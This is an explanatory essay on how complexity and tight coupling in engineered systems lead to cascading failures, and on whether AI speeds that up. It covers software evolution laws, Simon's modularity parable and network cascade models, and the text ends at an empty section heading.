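# Growing complexity in technological systems, cascading failure, and whether AI speeds it up

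## What complexity, coupling and cascading failure mean

Power grids, air traffic control and cloud software have a great many parts, and over the decades their owners have added parts and connected more of them together. Usually a fault in one part stays there, as when a fuse blows or a server restarts without users noticing. Occasionally a small fault spreads and disables much of the system, which engineers call a cascading failure. Sociologists, psychologists, physicians and software engineers have studied why this happens, and much of their work points to two properties of a system, how complex it is and how tightly its parts are coupled. A newer question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes such failures more likely.

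The case that it does has four premises:

1. The complexity of engineered systems tends to rise over time.
2. Complexity together with tight coupling makes cascading failures more likely, or larger, or both.
3. Human understanding limits how well people can prevent such failures and repair the damage.
4. AI adds complexity and change to these systems faster than it adds understanding of them.

Conclusion: as AI spreads through engineered systems, cascading failures will become more frequent or more severe, unless something else offsets the trend.

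Each premise can fail separately. Premise 1 is about a trend in interactions, so figures for growth alone, such as more power lines or more lines of code, do not settle it. Premise 2 requires both complexity and tight coupling, so it would not apply to a system that grows more complex while its coupling loosens. Premise 3 is much weaker wherever people can limit damage without understanding its cause. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from safety engineers at MIT, gives the example of lifeboats, which a ship can carry without anyone predicting every way it might sink. Premise 4 compares how fast AI adds complexity with how fast it improves understanding, and evidence that AI produces a lot of new code bears only on the first. If AI raised understanding faster than complexity, premises 1 to 3 would become reasons for using more of it. The conclusion also leaves open how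 bad the worst case could be, so getting from outages to a collapse of civilisation takes further premises.

### Complexity

Complexity is the number and variety of interactions among a system's parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic rough definition of a complex system, which is that it has many parts and they "interact in a nonsimple way". As a result, Simon argued, someone who knows the properties of every part and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily work out what the whole will do.

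Complexity is different from size. A warehouse with ten thousand identical shelves, each bolted to the floor, is large, but the load on one shelf doesn't affect the next, and anyone who understands one shelf understands them all. Repetition also shortens a system's description. Simon illustrated this with a square array of 64 letters built by repeating a few small blocks. Naming each block cuts the description to 35 symbols. The warehouse's description shrinks much further, to one drawing of a shelf and the number of shelves.

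A system with a few parts can be harder to predict than one with ten thousand if only the smaller system has feedback, meaning that a change in one part affects others that in turn affect it. An example is the electronic circuit that Leon Chua of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in 1983. It has only a handful of components, and high school students can build it, according to Brown University's *Chua Circuits*. Its voltages continuously affect one another, and at some settings they swing in a regular rhythm. Caltech's *Chua's Circuit*, an online simulation, lets the user lower one resistance in small steps until the rhythm gives way to chaos. The pattern then stops repeating, and two runs that start almost identically end up on entirely different paths.

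The circuit is an extreme case, and chaos is not the same thing as complexity. In *Measuring complexity* (2019), the mathematician Karoline Wiesner and the philosopher James Ladyman list conditions for a complex system, including many elements, many interactions, feedback, disorder and openness to the surroundings. A handful of components would not meet these conditions. But the circuit does show the effect of interaction separately from that of size, and Wiesner and Ladyman hold that the number of interactions matters as much as the number of elements.

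A system can grow larger without becoming more complex, although adding parts makes more connections possible. Ten parts can form 45 different pairs, and twenty can form 190, so doubling the parts more than quadruples the possible pairings. Most of those pairings never matter because, as Simon observed, most things are only weakly connected with most other things. Engineers can also limit connections deliberately through modularity, which means dividing a system into parts that interact only through a few well-defined interfaces.

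The complexity of a system cannot be measured directly. Wiesner and Ladyman argue that no single number could capture it, because complexity is a collection of features and each measure captures only one of them. *How can we think the complex?* similarly concludes that, within an agreed frame of reference, an observer can sometimes rank one system as more complex than another, but can do little more. Anyone testing premise 1 therefore has to use proxies, such as counts of connections, and argue that they track complexity.

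People confuse complexity with difficulty and unfamiliarity. According to *How can we think the complex?*, the word "complex" later came to mean "difficult" because complex systems are hard to describe. But a task can be difficult without being complex, like digging a long ditch by hand. Unfamiliar things can also seem complex. A visitor to a foreign city may find the ticket machines baffling on the first day and easy by the third, though the machines haven't changed.

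Writers on accidents do not always separate a system's complexity from people's understanding of it. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Charles Perrow on the theory of accidents he founded, lists "limited understanding" among the marks of a complex system, alongside feedback loops and parts that share a connection. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a short review from a US health agency, goes further and places complexity at the point where no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. That definition may be sensible for a hospital manager, but it is a poor one for the argument above. If complexity meant whatever people fail to foresee, premise 3 would be partly true by definition. How far a system's interactions exceed people's understanding of them needs to be established with evidence.

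### Coupling and slack

Coupling is how quickly and strongly a change in one part of a system affects other parts. A passenger who has four minutes to change trains will miss the second train if the first runs five minutes late, so the two trains are tightly coupled for that passenger. They would be loosely coupled if the passenger had forty minutes to change, because the passenger would still catch the second train after the same delay.

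The difference is slack, meaning spare capacity, time or substitutes that let a system absorb a fault. A spare tyre and a door key left with a neighbour are both slack. In computing, engineers can calculate how much slack a service needs. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter by Google engineers, gives the example of a service with a peak load of 19,000 requests per second, running on server clusters that each fail at 5,000. Four clusters could just carry the load, but the chapter recommends about six so that the service can keep running if two fail.

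In Perrow's account, a tightly coupled process cannot be delayed, must run in a fixed order, can reach its goal in only one way, and has little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers have to build buffers and substitutes into a tightly coupled system in advance, whereas loosely coupled systems often turn out to have them by chance. A tightly coupled system is therefore best protected against the faults its designers thought of.

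Coupling and complexity vary independently, and Perrow has an example of each without the other. A dam is tightly coupled and simple. If part of it gives way the engineers can see perfectly well what is happening, and they may still be unable to stop it. A university is complex and loosely coupled: its people and departments affect one another in all sorts of unplanned ways, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or take back a mistaken decision. Premise 2 is about systems that have both properties at once. (Perrow's own theory, that in such systems some accidents are inevitable, is a stronger claim.)

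### Latent defects, cascades and common causes

A latent defect is a fault in a running system that does no harm until particular conditions arise. A dead battery in a smoke alarm, for example, does no harm until there is a fire. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, compared such faults to germs that live in the body without causing illness until they combine with stress or some other outside factor. In Reason's account, the human failures behind these faults are mostly those of designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff, and occur long before the accident and far from the controls.

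Reason cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, of 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. It found 387 root causes, of which operators had initiated only about 8%. Most of the others came from maintenance or management decisions. The figures cover one industry over two years and depend on how the analysts defined their categories, but the imbalance is large. The physician Richard Cook adds in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a complex system always has several defects, and that these keep changing as new technology, reorganisations and repairs remove some and introduce others.

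A cascading failure spreads because each failed part makes the failure of others more likely. Suppose four people are carrying a piano downstairs and one lets go. The other three must each carry a third more weight, so a second person soon lets go, and the last two cannot hold the piano. Google's engineers give an example with two clusters of servers. Cluster A is handling 1,000 requests per second when cluster B fails and its 200 requests per second move to A. Cluster A cannot handle 1,200, so its servers begin to crash or miss their deadlines, and the number of requests it answers falls well below 1,000 per second. The total loss is then greater than the 200 requests per second that B had been handling.

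In a common-cause failure, many parts fail at once from a shared cause, without one failure triggering the next. An example is forty wedding guests falling ill because they ate the same fish. It would be a cascade if one guest arrived with influenza and the others caught it from each other over the following week. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of common-cause failures at commercial nuclear plants. *Common Cause Failures*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Pisa, lists typical sources: a power supply or control signal that several components need, an outside event such as a flood or fire, and a defect in equipment from a single vendor.

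A cascade and a common-cause failure can look identical from outside, since many things stop working in both, but they need different defences. A spare server helps against a cascade of overload because it takes some of the load, but it doesn't help against a common cause if it runs the same faulty program as the others. One kind of failure can also start the other, as when a shared defect disables a third of the servers and the resulting overload makes the rest fail.

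### Telling accumulated complexity from other causes

Plenty of large failures happen in complex systems without complexity being the reason. A failure counts as one of accumulated complexity if it meets all of these conditions:

- several conditions, each harmless alone, had to combine;
- the people in charge could not readily foresee the combination;
- people had added the parts over time, for separate reasons.

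A hypothetical office block meets these conditions. The owners fit electric locks to keep burglars out. Some years later, a fire inspector has them wire the alarm to release every lock. The insurer then asks for a device that traps thieves by stopping the lifts whenever an outside door is unlocked at night. One night, burnt toast on the fifth floor sets off the alarm. The alarm unlocks the doors, which stops the lifts. The only guard, on the way up to investigate, is stuck between floors while anyone can walk in from the street. Each device worked as its installer intended, but nobody had compared the three sets of drawings.

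Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells an example of Perrow's in which somebody misses an interview because of a cracked coffee pot, car keys left behind a locked door, a neighbour's car that won't start and a bus strike. Small misfortunes combine here too, but this is an accident of interaction rather than accumulation, because nobody had built up that morning's arrangements piece by piece.

The condition about combination is the easiest to meet, and may be too easy. Cook holds that catastrophe always requires several failures together, but investigators who describe any accident in enough detail will find several things that all had to be true for it to happen. Perrow complained that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, while no one examines the plants that had both and ran safely. The claim that a condition was "harmless alone" therefore needs its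 own evidence, for instance that the same system, or similar ones, had run for years with it present.

Foresight is the hardest to judge. Cook points out that people who know the outcome overrate how obvious it was beforehand. Managers may make the opposite error, since they have good reason to say afterwards that nobody could have known. The best evidence is warnings, test results and near misses from before the failure. Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee every trigger, though people could and should anticipate some. He also thought that investigators with enough access and knowledge could assess the latent failures in advance. The judgement therefore depends a good deal on what "readily" means. Accumulation is easier to check, because purchase records and change logs are dated.

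These conditions matter because four rival explanations fit many of the same events, and a failure that one of them explains is weak evidence for premise 2.

The first is dependence on one supplier. If thousands of firms run the same product, a single defect may disrupt them all without any other fault. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) treats concentration as a danger in its own right and decentralisation as the cure. Another is underinvestment, where the owners know of a weakness and do not pay to fix it. Perrow describes a reinsurance company that found it could earn more by trading currencies than by judging risks. It hired traders and cut its property inspectors, and the remaining inspectors accepted properties that were too risky, which led to foreseeable fires and explosions.

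Carelessness covers cases in which people ignored warnings or broke rules. Perrow puts the Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters in this category, as management failures that complexity and coupling contributed to but did not cause, although he is the theorist most associated with the opposite view. The last category is attack. *Risky business*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a later book by Perrow, sorts disasters by cause into deliberate, natural and industrial ones. Complexity may give an attacker more ways in, but the attacker searches for the harmful combination, whereas in an accident it comes about by chance.

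The remedies also differ. Other causes of failure call for a second supplier, a bigger maintenance budget, better discipline or stronger defences. Only accumulated complexity calls for removing parts or loosening the links between them. The wrong diagnosis can do harm. For example, a second supplier usually requires extra equipment to switch between the two, which adds another part that can interact with the rest of the system. In Cook's view, the fixes made after an accident usually leave a system more complex and more tightly coupled.

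In practice the explanations overlap. Perrow notes that pressure to produce more causes more small failures, which gives them more chances to interact. An underfunded system may then fail through a combination that nobody foresaw. If the same neglect would also have brought down a simpler system with more slack, complexity was not the reason for the failure.

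## Why engineered systems tend to grow more complex

Much of the evidence that engineered systems tend to grow more complex comes from software, because programmers keep a dated record of their changes. In the late 1960s the computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how IBM wrote its programs, and then followed the growth of OS/360, an operating system for the company's mainframe computers. Over the next few decades he condensed his observations into eight "laws of software evolution". The law of continuing change holds that people must keep adapting a program or it becomes steadily less satisfactory. The law of increasing complexity, as worded in Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, holds that a program's complexity rises as people change it "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". Both laws apply only to programs that do a job in the real world. A payroll program, for example,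 has to change when tax rules or pay scales do, while a program that only calculates square roots can be finished.

According to Lehman, programs grow more complex because programmers fit each change to the program as it stands, so the links among its parts multiply without any overall plan. Programmers can restructure the program, but that takes time away from adding new functions. If they don't restructure it, each addition takes longer. Lehman therefore expected growth to slow with age in either case.

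The word "unless" makes the law of increasing complexity hard to refute, because any fall in complexity can be explained by supposing that somebody did the work to reduce it. Checking this would mean measuring that work separately. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, note that even with full records it is hard to tell which changes programmers made to reduce complexity. The law is probably best read as a claim about what happens when nobody does this work. Premise 1 also requires that people usually do too little of it.

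### How complexity builds up

New features are the most obvious source of complexity. Fred Brooks, who had managed IBM's OS/360 project, observed in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that people who like a program try it on jobs at the edge of what it was built for, then ask for new features. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's phones and servers, had roughly 10,000 lines of code in 1991, according to *OSFoundry* (2026), a paper on building operating systems with AI. By mid-2026 it had more than 43 million, Wallen reported in *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*. Phones need the kernel to save power, and cloud companies need it to keep customers' programs apart on shared machines. *OSFoundry* points out that new hardware has forced changes to assumptions that several parts of the kernel share, so some of this growth also added interactions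 between parts.

Exceptions and safety devices build up in a different way, and the economist W. Brian Arthur has described it most fully. Frank Whittle's first jet engine, from the 1930s, had a few hundred parts, of which only one moved. Arthur (2008), in *Technologies and Improvement*, traces what happened to its compressor:

1. Designers wanted higher air pressure, so they used an assembly of many compressors.
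2. The assembly had to work at different altitudes and speeds, so they added guide vanes to regulate the incoming air.
3. The vanes needed a control system to sense the conditions and adjust them.
4. The compressed air could now surge backwards through the engine, so the designers added valves to release it.
5. The valves needed sensors and controls of their own.

Engineers push a technology until some part reaches a limit, add a subsystem to get round the limit, and then find that the subsystem has limits too. Arthur calls this structural deepening. A modern aircraft engine is 40 to 50 times as powerful as Whittle's and has more than 22,000 parts. The part count measures size, but interactions must have grown as well, because engineers added each part to act on another. The release valves, for example, protect against a danger that earlier improvements had created.

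In *Why Do Things Become More Complex?* (1993), Arthur proposed a general law along these lines and extended it to tax codes, legal systems and scientific theories. He supports the law with examples rather than a sample of technologies, so the essay is better evidence of how complexity builds up than of how often it does. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter has made a related argument about whole societies.

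Compatibility keeps old parts in place after their purpose has mostly gone. Successful software outlives the machines it was written for, as Brooks noted, and then has to work with new ones as well. Intel introduced the i486 processor in 1989, but the Linux developers took the first step towards dropping support for it only in *Linux 7.1* (2026). While they supported it, anyone changing nearby code had to avoid breaking that support.

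The last mechanism is the local fix that makes more work for other people. Suppose a programmer finds that one report rounds a total wrongly. Correcting the shared calculation would mean checking twelve other reports, which takes three days. Adding a special case for the one report takes an hour, but everyone who later works on the calculation has to know about it. Programmers call such shortcomings technical debt, and the people who have to deal with them are often not the ones who introduced them.

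This is the main reason to think people do too little of the work to limit complexity that Lehman's "unless" clause calls for. Neamtiu and colleagues report that programmers rarely set out to reduce complexity, and that when a release did reduce it, this was usually a by-product of a large redesign. Arthur saw something similar in universities, where a new office creates careers and the people in them outlast any pressure to close it.

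### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Lehman's laws have had a mixed record since the 1990s, when researchers gained access to the full history of open-source programs. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the literature and listed nine main studies of such programs. All nine supported the laws of continuing change and continuing growth. Eight gave evidence against the law of increasing complexity, some only in part, and the ninth was a qualitative review without measurements.

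This is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it looks, because five of those eight measured only size and growth, which tests Lehman's side prediction that complexity slows a program's growth. Godfrey and Tu (2000), in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, examined 96 versions of the Linux kernel and found growth speeding up, though they had expected it to slow. Lehman dismissed Linux as an anomaly, partly because Godfrey and Tu had counted lines of code and the original work had counted modules. But Herraiz and colleagues cite comparisons across thousands of programs in which the two measures gave similar results.

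A better defence of Lehman is that his prediction assumed limited resources. Linux kept attracting programmers, and 2,589 people contributed to version 7.1 alone. Growth can continue despite rising complexity if enough new people join to do the work. Complexity may also not have been much of a burden, and growth figures are consistent with both explanations.

Researchers who measured complexity directly got different answers depending on the measure. The usual measure is cyclomatic complexity, which is one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions in a piece of code. Israeli and Feitelson, in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, tracked it across 810 versions released over 14 years and found that the average per function was falling. They attribute this mainly to the addition of many small functions. For example, if a program has ten functions that score 20 each and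 developers add ninety that score 2 each, the average drops from 20 to 3.8 without anyone simplifying the original functions, while the total rises from 200 to 380.

Neamtiu and colleagues applied several measures to the same nine open-source programs, across 705 releases. One measure is the number of links between modules through shared variables. They also divided two of the measures by the number of possible pairs of modules, to adjust for size.

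| Measure | Programs with a clear rise, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity, unadjusted | 9 |
| Links through shared variables, unadjusted | 9 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, per possible pair of modules | 3 |
| Average number of calls per function | 2 |
| Links through shared variables, per possible pair of modules | 1 |

The adjustment has a large effect on programs that grow. Samba, a file-sharing program and the largest of the nine, went from 2 modules in 1993 to 479 in 2009. Two modules can form one pair and 479 can form 114,481, so Samba would have needed more than 100,000 times as many links to keep the adjusted figure level. Most possible pairs of modules have little to do with each other, so this kind of adjusted figure will fall in almost any program that grows.

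The unadjusted counts are more relevant to premise 1, which concerns the number of interactions, because a fault can spread along any of them. Averages per function matter more to a programmer who has to edit one function. By the unadjusted counts, complexity rose in all nine programs, but Neamtiu and colleagues had picked programs with long histories and active maintainers. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016), a review, describes an analysis of 108 fairly small open-source projects. Its measure of complexity combined how much a program's modules depend on one another with how poorly the contents of each module belong together. Only a cluster of 38 projects showed a rise. So the premise seems safe for large programs that people keep using and extending, but doubtful as a statement about all software.

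Every measure also has faults. Counting lines of code reveals little about how the parts of a program interact. The drivers for AMD's graphics chips make up over 6.3 million of the Linux kernel's nearly 44 million lines, according to Antipov (2026), in *108 тысяч файлов и почти 44 млн строк*, but a computer without such a chip runs none of them. Cyclomatic complexity can be as high for a long, simple list of checks as for tangled code. A function that compares a device's code with sixty known codes, one after another, scores about 60, above a common limit of 50, though it is easy to read. Jbara, Matan and Feitelson, in *High-MCC Functions in the Linux Kernel*, counted more than 800 functions above that limit and found that developers keep making extensive changes to some of them, apparently without great trouble.

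### Essential and accidental complexity

Where complexity does rise, some of it may be avoidable. Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which belong to the job itself, and accidental ones, which come from the tools people use to do it. The tax bands, overtime and parental leave that a payroll program has to handle are essential difficulties. Having to decide where in the processor to keep each number is an accidental one, which high-level programming languages have largely removed. Brooks reported that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

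The distinction limits what better tools can do. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing all of it multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*). With a share of one half, output doubles. A tenfold gain would need a share of nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that so much accidental work was left by 1986, though he did not measure the shares.

Brooks also argued that essential complexity rises faster than size. When two parts of a program are alike, programmers merge them into one shared routine, so a larger program has more distinct parts rather than more copies of the same ones. Much of the complexity a program must handle is also arbitrary, because the program has to conform to systems other people designed, and redesigning it cannot remove that complexity.

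Complexity that is essential in one part of a system might still be removable through a change elsewhere. If a legislature simplified the tax code, every payroll program in the country could shrink. Whether complexity is essential therefore depends on who is trying to remove it, and most engineers can change only their own part.

### What modularity buys

If much of the complexity has to stay, engineers can arrange it so that faults do less damage. Simon illustrated this in 1962 with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts it down to answer the phone, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable subassembly, then joins ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

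Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either watchmaker adds a part. To finish a watch, Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but has a 0.99^10, or about 90%, chance of completing any one of them without interruption.

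If a step is one attempt to add a part, adding *n* parts in a row takes an average of (0.99^−*n* − 1)/0.01 steps. Ten parts take 10.6 steps on average, so Hora needs about 1,170 steps for a whole watch, while Tempus needs about 2.3 million. Working nonstop at one step a minute, Hora finishes in just under twenty hours and Tempus in nearly four and a half years.

Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon's figure was "about four thousand" because he used a shortcut that counts roughly five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, although a completed subassembly takes ten. The moral is the same with either figure.

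The chance of interruption makes a much larger difference. If it falls from 1% to 0.1%, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, taking 1,000 steps against Hora's 1,110, because Hora needs extra steps to join the subassemblies. How much modularity helps therefore depends on how often things go wrong.

Simon says the two watches are equally complex, so modularity limited how far a disturbance spreads without making the product less complex. His other example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, but the rooms take days to match one another. The rooms still affect each other, but so slowly that an engineer can treat each one separately in the short run.

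Modularity may even raise complexity in the long run. In Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Hora builds watches from stable subassemblies, while Tempus builds them part by part and has to start over whenever he is interrupted. Hora could stay in business making a watch of 10,000 parts, but Tempus could not. Simon concluded that complex systems have time to come into existence only if they are built in layers of stable subassemblies.

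### Whether simplification removes complexity or moves it

The strongest evidence against a steady rise in complexity is that people sometimes simplify on a large scale. Whittle's jet engine replaced piston engines that Arthur describes as "incurably complicated", then became complicated itself. Arthur thinks simplicity and complexity alternate, "with complication usually gaining a net edge over time". In *On the Evolution of Complexity* (1993), he adds that this growth comes in bursts and can reverse. Software histories fit this description fairly well. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) measured the entropy, or disorder, of open-source programs and found that it rose over time in most of them, but unevenly. Within 50 consecutive changes, it could double and then drop by 10 to 50%.

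Deleting parts is the simplest way to reduce a system's complexity. The developers of Linux 7.1 deleted 405,916 lines, including the code for several obsolete network protocols and devices, but they also added 751,785. *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel* (Rudra, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, deleted a driver with no known users because AI tools kept sending useless reports of bugs in it. The driver had been just as useless before the reports, but keeping it had taken the maintainers little work.

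Standards can also remove interactions. If twenty programs each store data in their own way, and every pair has to exchange it, programmers must handle 190 pairings. With one common format, they need twenty converters, one for each program. Brooks credits Unix, an operating system from the 1970s, with this kind of gain because its unified file formats let programs use one another's output.

Abstraction, which hides details behind a simpler interface, is a more doubtful case. A program in a high-level language is short because a compiler, itself a large program, translates it into instructions for the processor. The details have moved into the compiler, but this still saves work because a few specialists now handle them once for everybody. Simon remarked, in discussing how people describe systems, that there is no conservation law of complexity, so moving part of it can change the total. The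 drawback is that most programmers no longer know what happens below the interface, and a defect in the compiler can affect every program built with it.

The same happens when programmers import packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. Replacing 500 lines with one package shortens the program, but if that package needs forty others, the program now depends on 41 more packages, most of which the programmer has probably never looked at. The program is simpler if complexity is measured by the programmer's own lines, but more complex if it is measured by dependencies. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) measured the complexity of whole collections of packages by dependencies per package, and found partial support for Lehman's law of increasing complexity there too.

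## How one failure becomes many

A system can become less reliable as it grows without any cascade. Suppose it works only when all *n* of its parts work, and each part has its own chance *F* of failing in a given month, whatever happens to the others. Multiplying the parts' chances of working gives the chance that they all work, so the chance of a breakdown is:

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

If 100 parts each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 such parts, it is 63%. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* uses farming to illustrate dependence on many parts. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow what it lacked from neighbours. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, specialised chips and a remote server that calculates where to water the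 maize.

The formula includes the number of parts but not their interactions, so it supports a claim about size rather than premise 2. Backups also change the result. If each of the 100 parts has a spare that fails independently, a part and its spare fail together one time in a million, and the chance of a breakdown falls from 9.5% to 0.01%. But if one failure in ten also disables the spare, perhaps because both use the same power supply, the chance is about 1%. The result depends most on the assumption that failures are independent, which is false by definition in a cascade.

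### When the survivors inherit the load

Suppose *N* servers share their work equally. Each carries a load *L* and can carry at most *C*, so the total work is *NL*. If *k* servers fail, the other *N* − *k* must each carry *NL*/(*N* − *k*), and they survive only if:

*NL*/(*N* − *k*) ≤ *C*

Rearranging gives *k* ≤ *N*(1 − *L*/*C*). Ten servers can lose two if they normally run at 80% of capacity, but none if they run at 92%.

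| Servers lost, out of ten | Load on each survivor, starting from 80% | Load on each survivor, starting from 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 92% |
| 1 | 89% | 102% |
| 2 | 100% | 115% |
| 3 | 114% | 131% |

In the busier group, losing the first server overloads the other nine, and the cascade continues until none is left. The servers are connected as before, but only 15% more work has left them with too little spare capacity to absorb the loss.

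The collapse also requires the servers to accept every request. If they rejected 20 of every 920, nine servers could handle the remaining 900.

### Overload in networks

In a power grid or on the internet, load does not spread evenly over the survivors. The physicists Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), modelled what happens instead:

1. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of such paths that run through it.
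2. Each node has a capacity of (1 + *a*) times its initial load, where *a* is its spare margin.
3. One node fails, and the traffic moves to new shortest paths.
4. Any node now above its capacity fails too, and the traffic moves again, until no node is overloaded.

Motter and Lai tried this on networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links. With a margin of 20%, losing one of the busiest nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even a margin of 100% did not prevent serious damage. Losing a random node rarely did much, because most nodes carry little traffic. In a network where every node had three links, no cascade occurred even with a margin of only 5%.

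They also modelled the western US grid, where the loss of one heavily loaded node left less than half the network connected, again with a margin of 100%. In *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015), a similar model of the British grid gave every line a margin of 50%. One failed line still set off failures far away, which a check of only the neighbouring lines would have missed. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) examined larger initial damage and found that networks kept most of their nodes until the damage reached a critical level, above which they disintegrated.

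### Thresholds and mutual dependence

Failures can also spread without overload. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied networks in which a node changes state once a certain share of its neighbours has done so. Watts had fads and opinions in mind as well as infrastructure, but the rule also fits firms that trade with one another. Suppose each firm has to stop work when at least 18% of its trading partners stop. A firm with five partners stops when it loses one, because that is 20% of them, while a firm with six loses only 17% and carries on. If every firm had five partners, one failure could stop five more firms, and each of those could stop up to four others, but the first failure would not spread if every firm had six.

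Real networks are mixed, so Watts worked out an average. Let *p*ₖ be the share of nodes with *k* neighbours, *r*ₖ the chance that such a node fails when one neighbour does, and *z* the average number of neighbours. In a large random network, a small shock can set off a cascade across the whole network if, adding up over all values of *k*:

Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*r*ₖ*p*ₖ > *z*

Dividing both sides by *z* gives the condition that each failure causes more than one further failure on average, much as an epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person.

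In Watts's simulations with the threshold at 18%, large cascades occurred when nodes had between about one and six neighbours on average. Below that range, the network was too fragmented for failures to travel. Close to the upper end, most nodes had too many neighbours for one neighbour's failure to make them fail, so nearly every shock died out at once. In one set of 1,000 random shocks, 999 died out, which would have made the network look very safe, but the other took down practically the whole network.

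Many systems also depend on a second network. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) gave the example of power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need power stations for electricity. In their model, each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. Removing some power stations disables the computers that depend on them. This can cut other computers off from the largest cluster, so they fail too and disable their own power stations. Failures pass back and forth between the networks until all the remaining nodes can work or none are left.

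Suppose the links within each network are random and average *k* per node, and a fraction *p* of the nodes survives the initial damage. The fraction *P* that still works at the end satisfies:

- for a single network, *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*));
- for two interdependent networks, *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

The term in brackets is the probability that a node belongs to the largest cluster. It is squared because interdependent nodes must belong to the largest cluster in both networks. With an average of four links per node, a single network's largest cluster shrinks gradually and disappears when damage reaches 75%. The interdependent pair collapses at 39% damage, when the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to almost zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, draws the same contrast between gradual and abrupt collapse.

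Close to the tipping point, chance determines whether a network survives. When Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes with the same expected damage, some kept a large working cluster while others broke up completely. They also found that nodes with very many links, which hold a single network together after random damage, become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, because such a node may depend on a partner with few links. These results assume that a node always fails when its partner does. However, a control centre with its own diesel generator can keep working when its power station fails, and every such backup weakens the feedback between the networks.

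### How well the models fit real grids

When a power line fails, its load divides among all the available routes according to the laws of circuits, rather than simply moving to the neighbouring lines. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) gives a small example in which one node fails. A simple network model would pass the failed node's load to the two nodes next to it. In an actual circuit, the current flows through other nodes, and one of those two neighbours ends up carrying none.

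Hines and colleagues tested how closely the loss of connections in a power grid tracks the size of the blackout. They removed up to ten nodes, chosen in various ways, from each of 40 areas of the eastern US grid, and calculated blackout size with a simulation that approximated the physics. The correlation was 0.477, so lost connections accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10% still produced very large blackouts. Removing the nodes with the most links caused the greatest loss of connections, but removing those that carried the most power caused the largest blackouts.

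This is a serious objection to using such models for planning, but it doesn't refute all of their results. In the simulation with realistic physics, removing the ten busiest nodes blacked out 72% of an area on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the least busy ones. A few heavily loaded nodes seem to matter far more than the rest, as Motter and Lai had found. Hines and colleagues also tested measures of connection rather than Motter and Lai's cascade model itself, and they checked those measures against a simulation, not records of real blackouts. The simple network models are good evidence that a small fault can spread very far, but a utility should not use them to choose which substation to protect.

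### What added links do

Connecting the parts of a system lets them share load, but it also lets a failure spread. Pooling servers, for example, makes failures rarer but larger. Suppose 100 servers run at 92% of capacity. In one shared pool, they can survive eight losses, but the ninth overloads the rest and brings down all 100. If the owner divides them into ten separate groups of ten, the first loss brings down its whole group, but the other 90 servers keep working.

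The effect of adding links differs across network models. More links reduced the damage in Motter and Lai's simulations, though they noted that cost limits how many a network can have. In Watts's model, adding links to a sparse network makes large cascades possible, but adding many more makes them rare and then impossible. Buldyrev and colleagues modeled two networks that depend on each other. Extra links within each network make the pair sturdier, while the dependence between the networks makes it fragile.

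How a new link affects the risk of a cascade depends largely on whether it is an alternative or a requirement. A second power line to a hospital is an alternative, while a booking system that the hospital needs to admit patients is a requirement and gives it one more way to fail. Premise 2 therefore needs the qualification that extra interactions make cascades more likely when most of them are requirements. Extra alternatives can also do harm if the owners respond by running everything closer to its limit.

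### Failures that outlast their trigger

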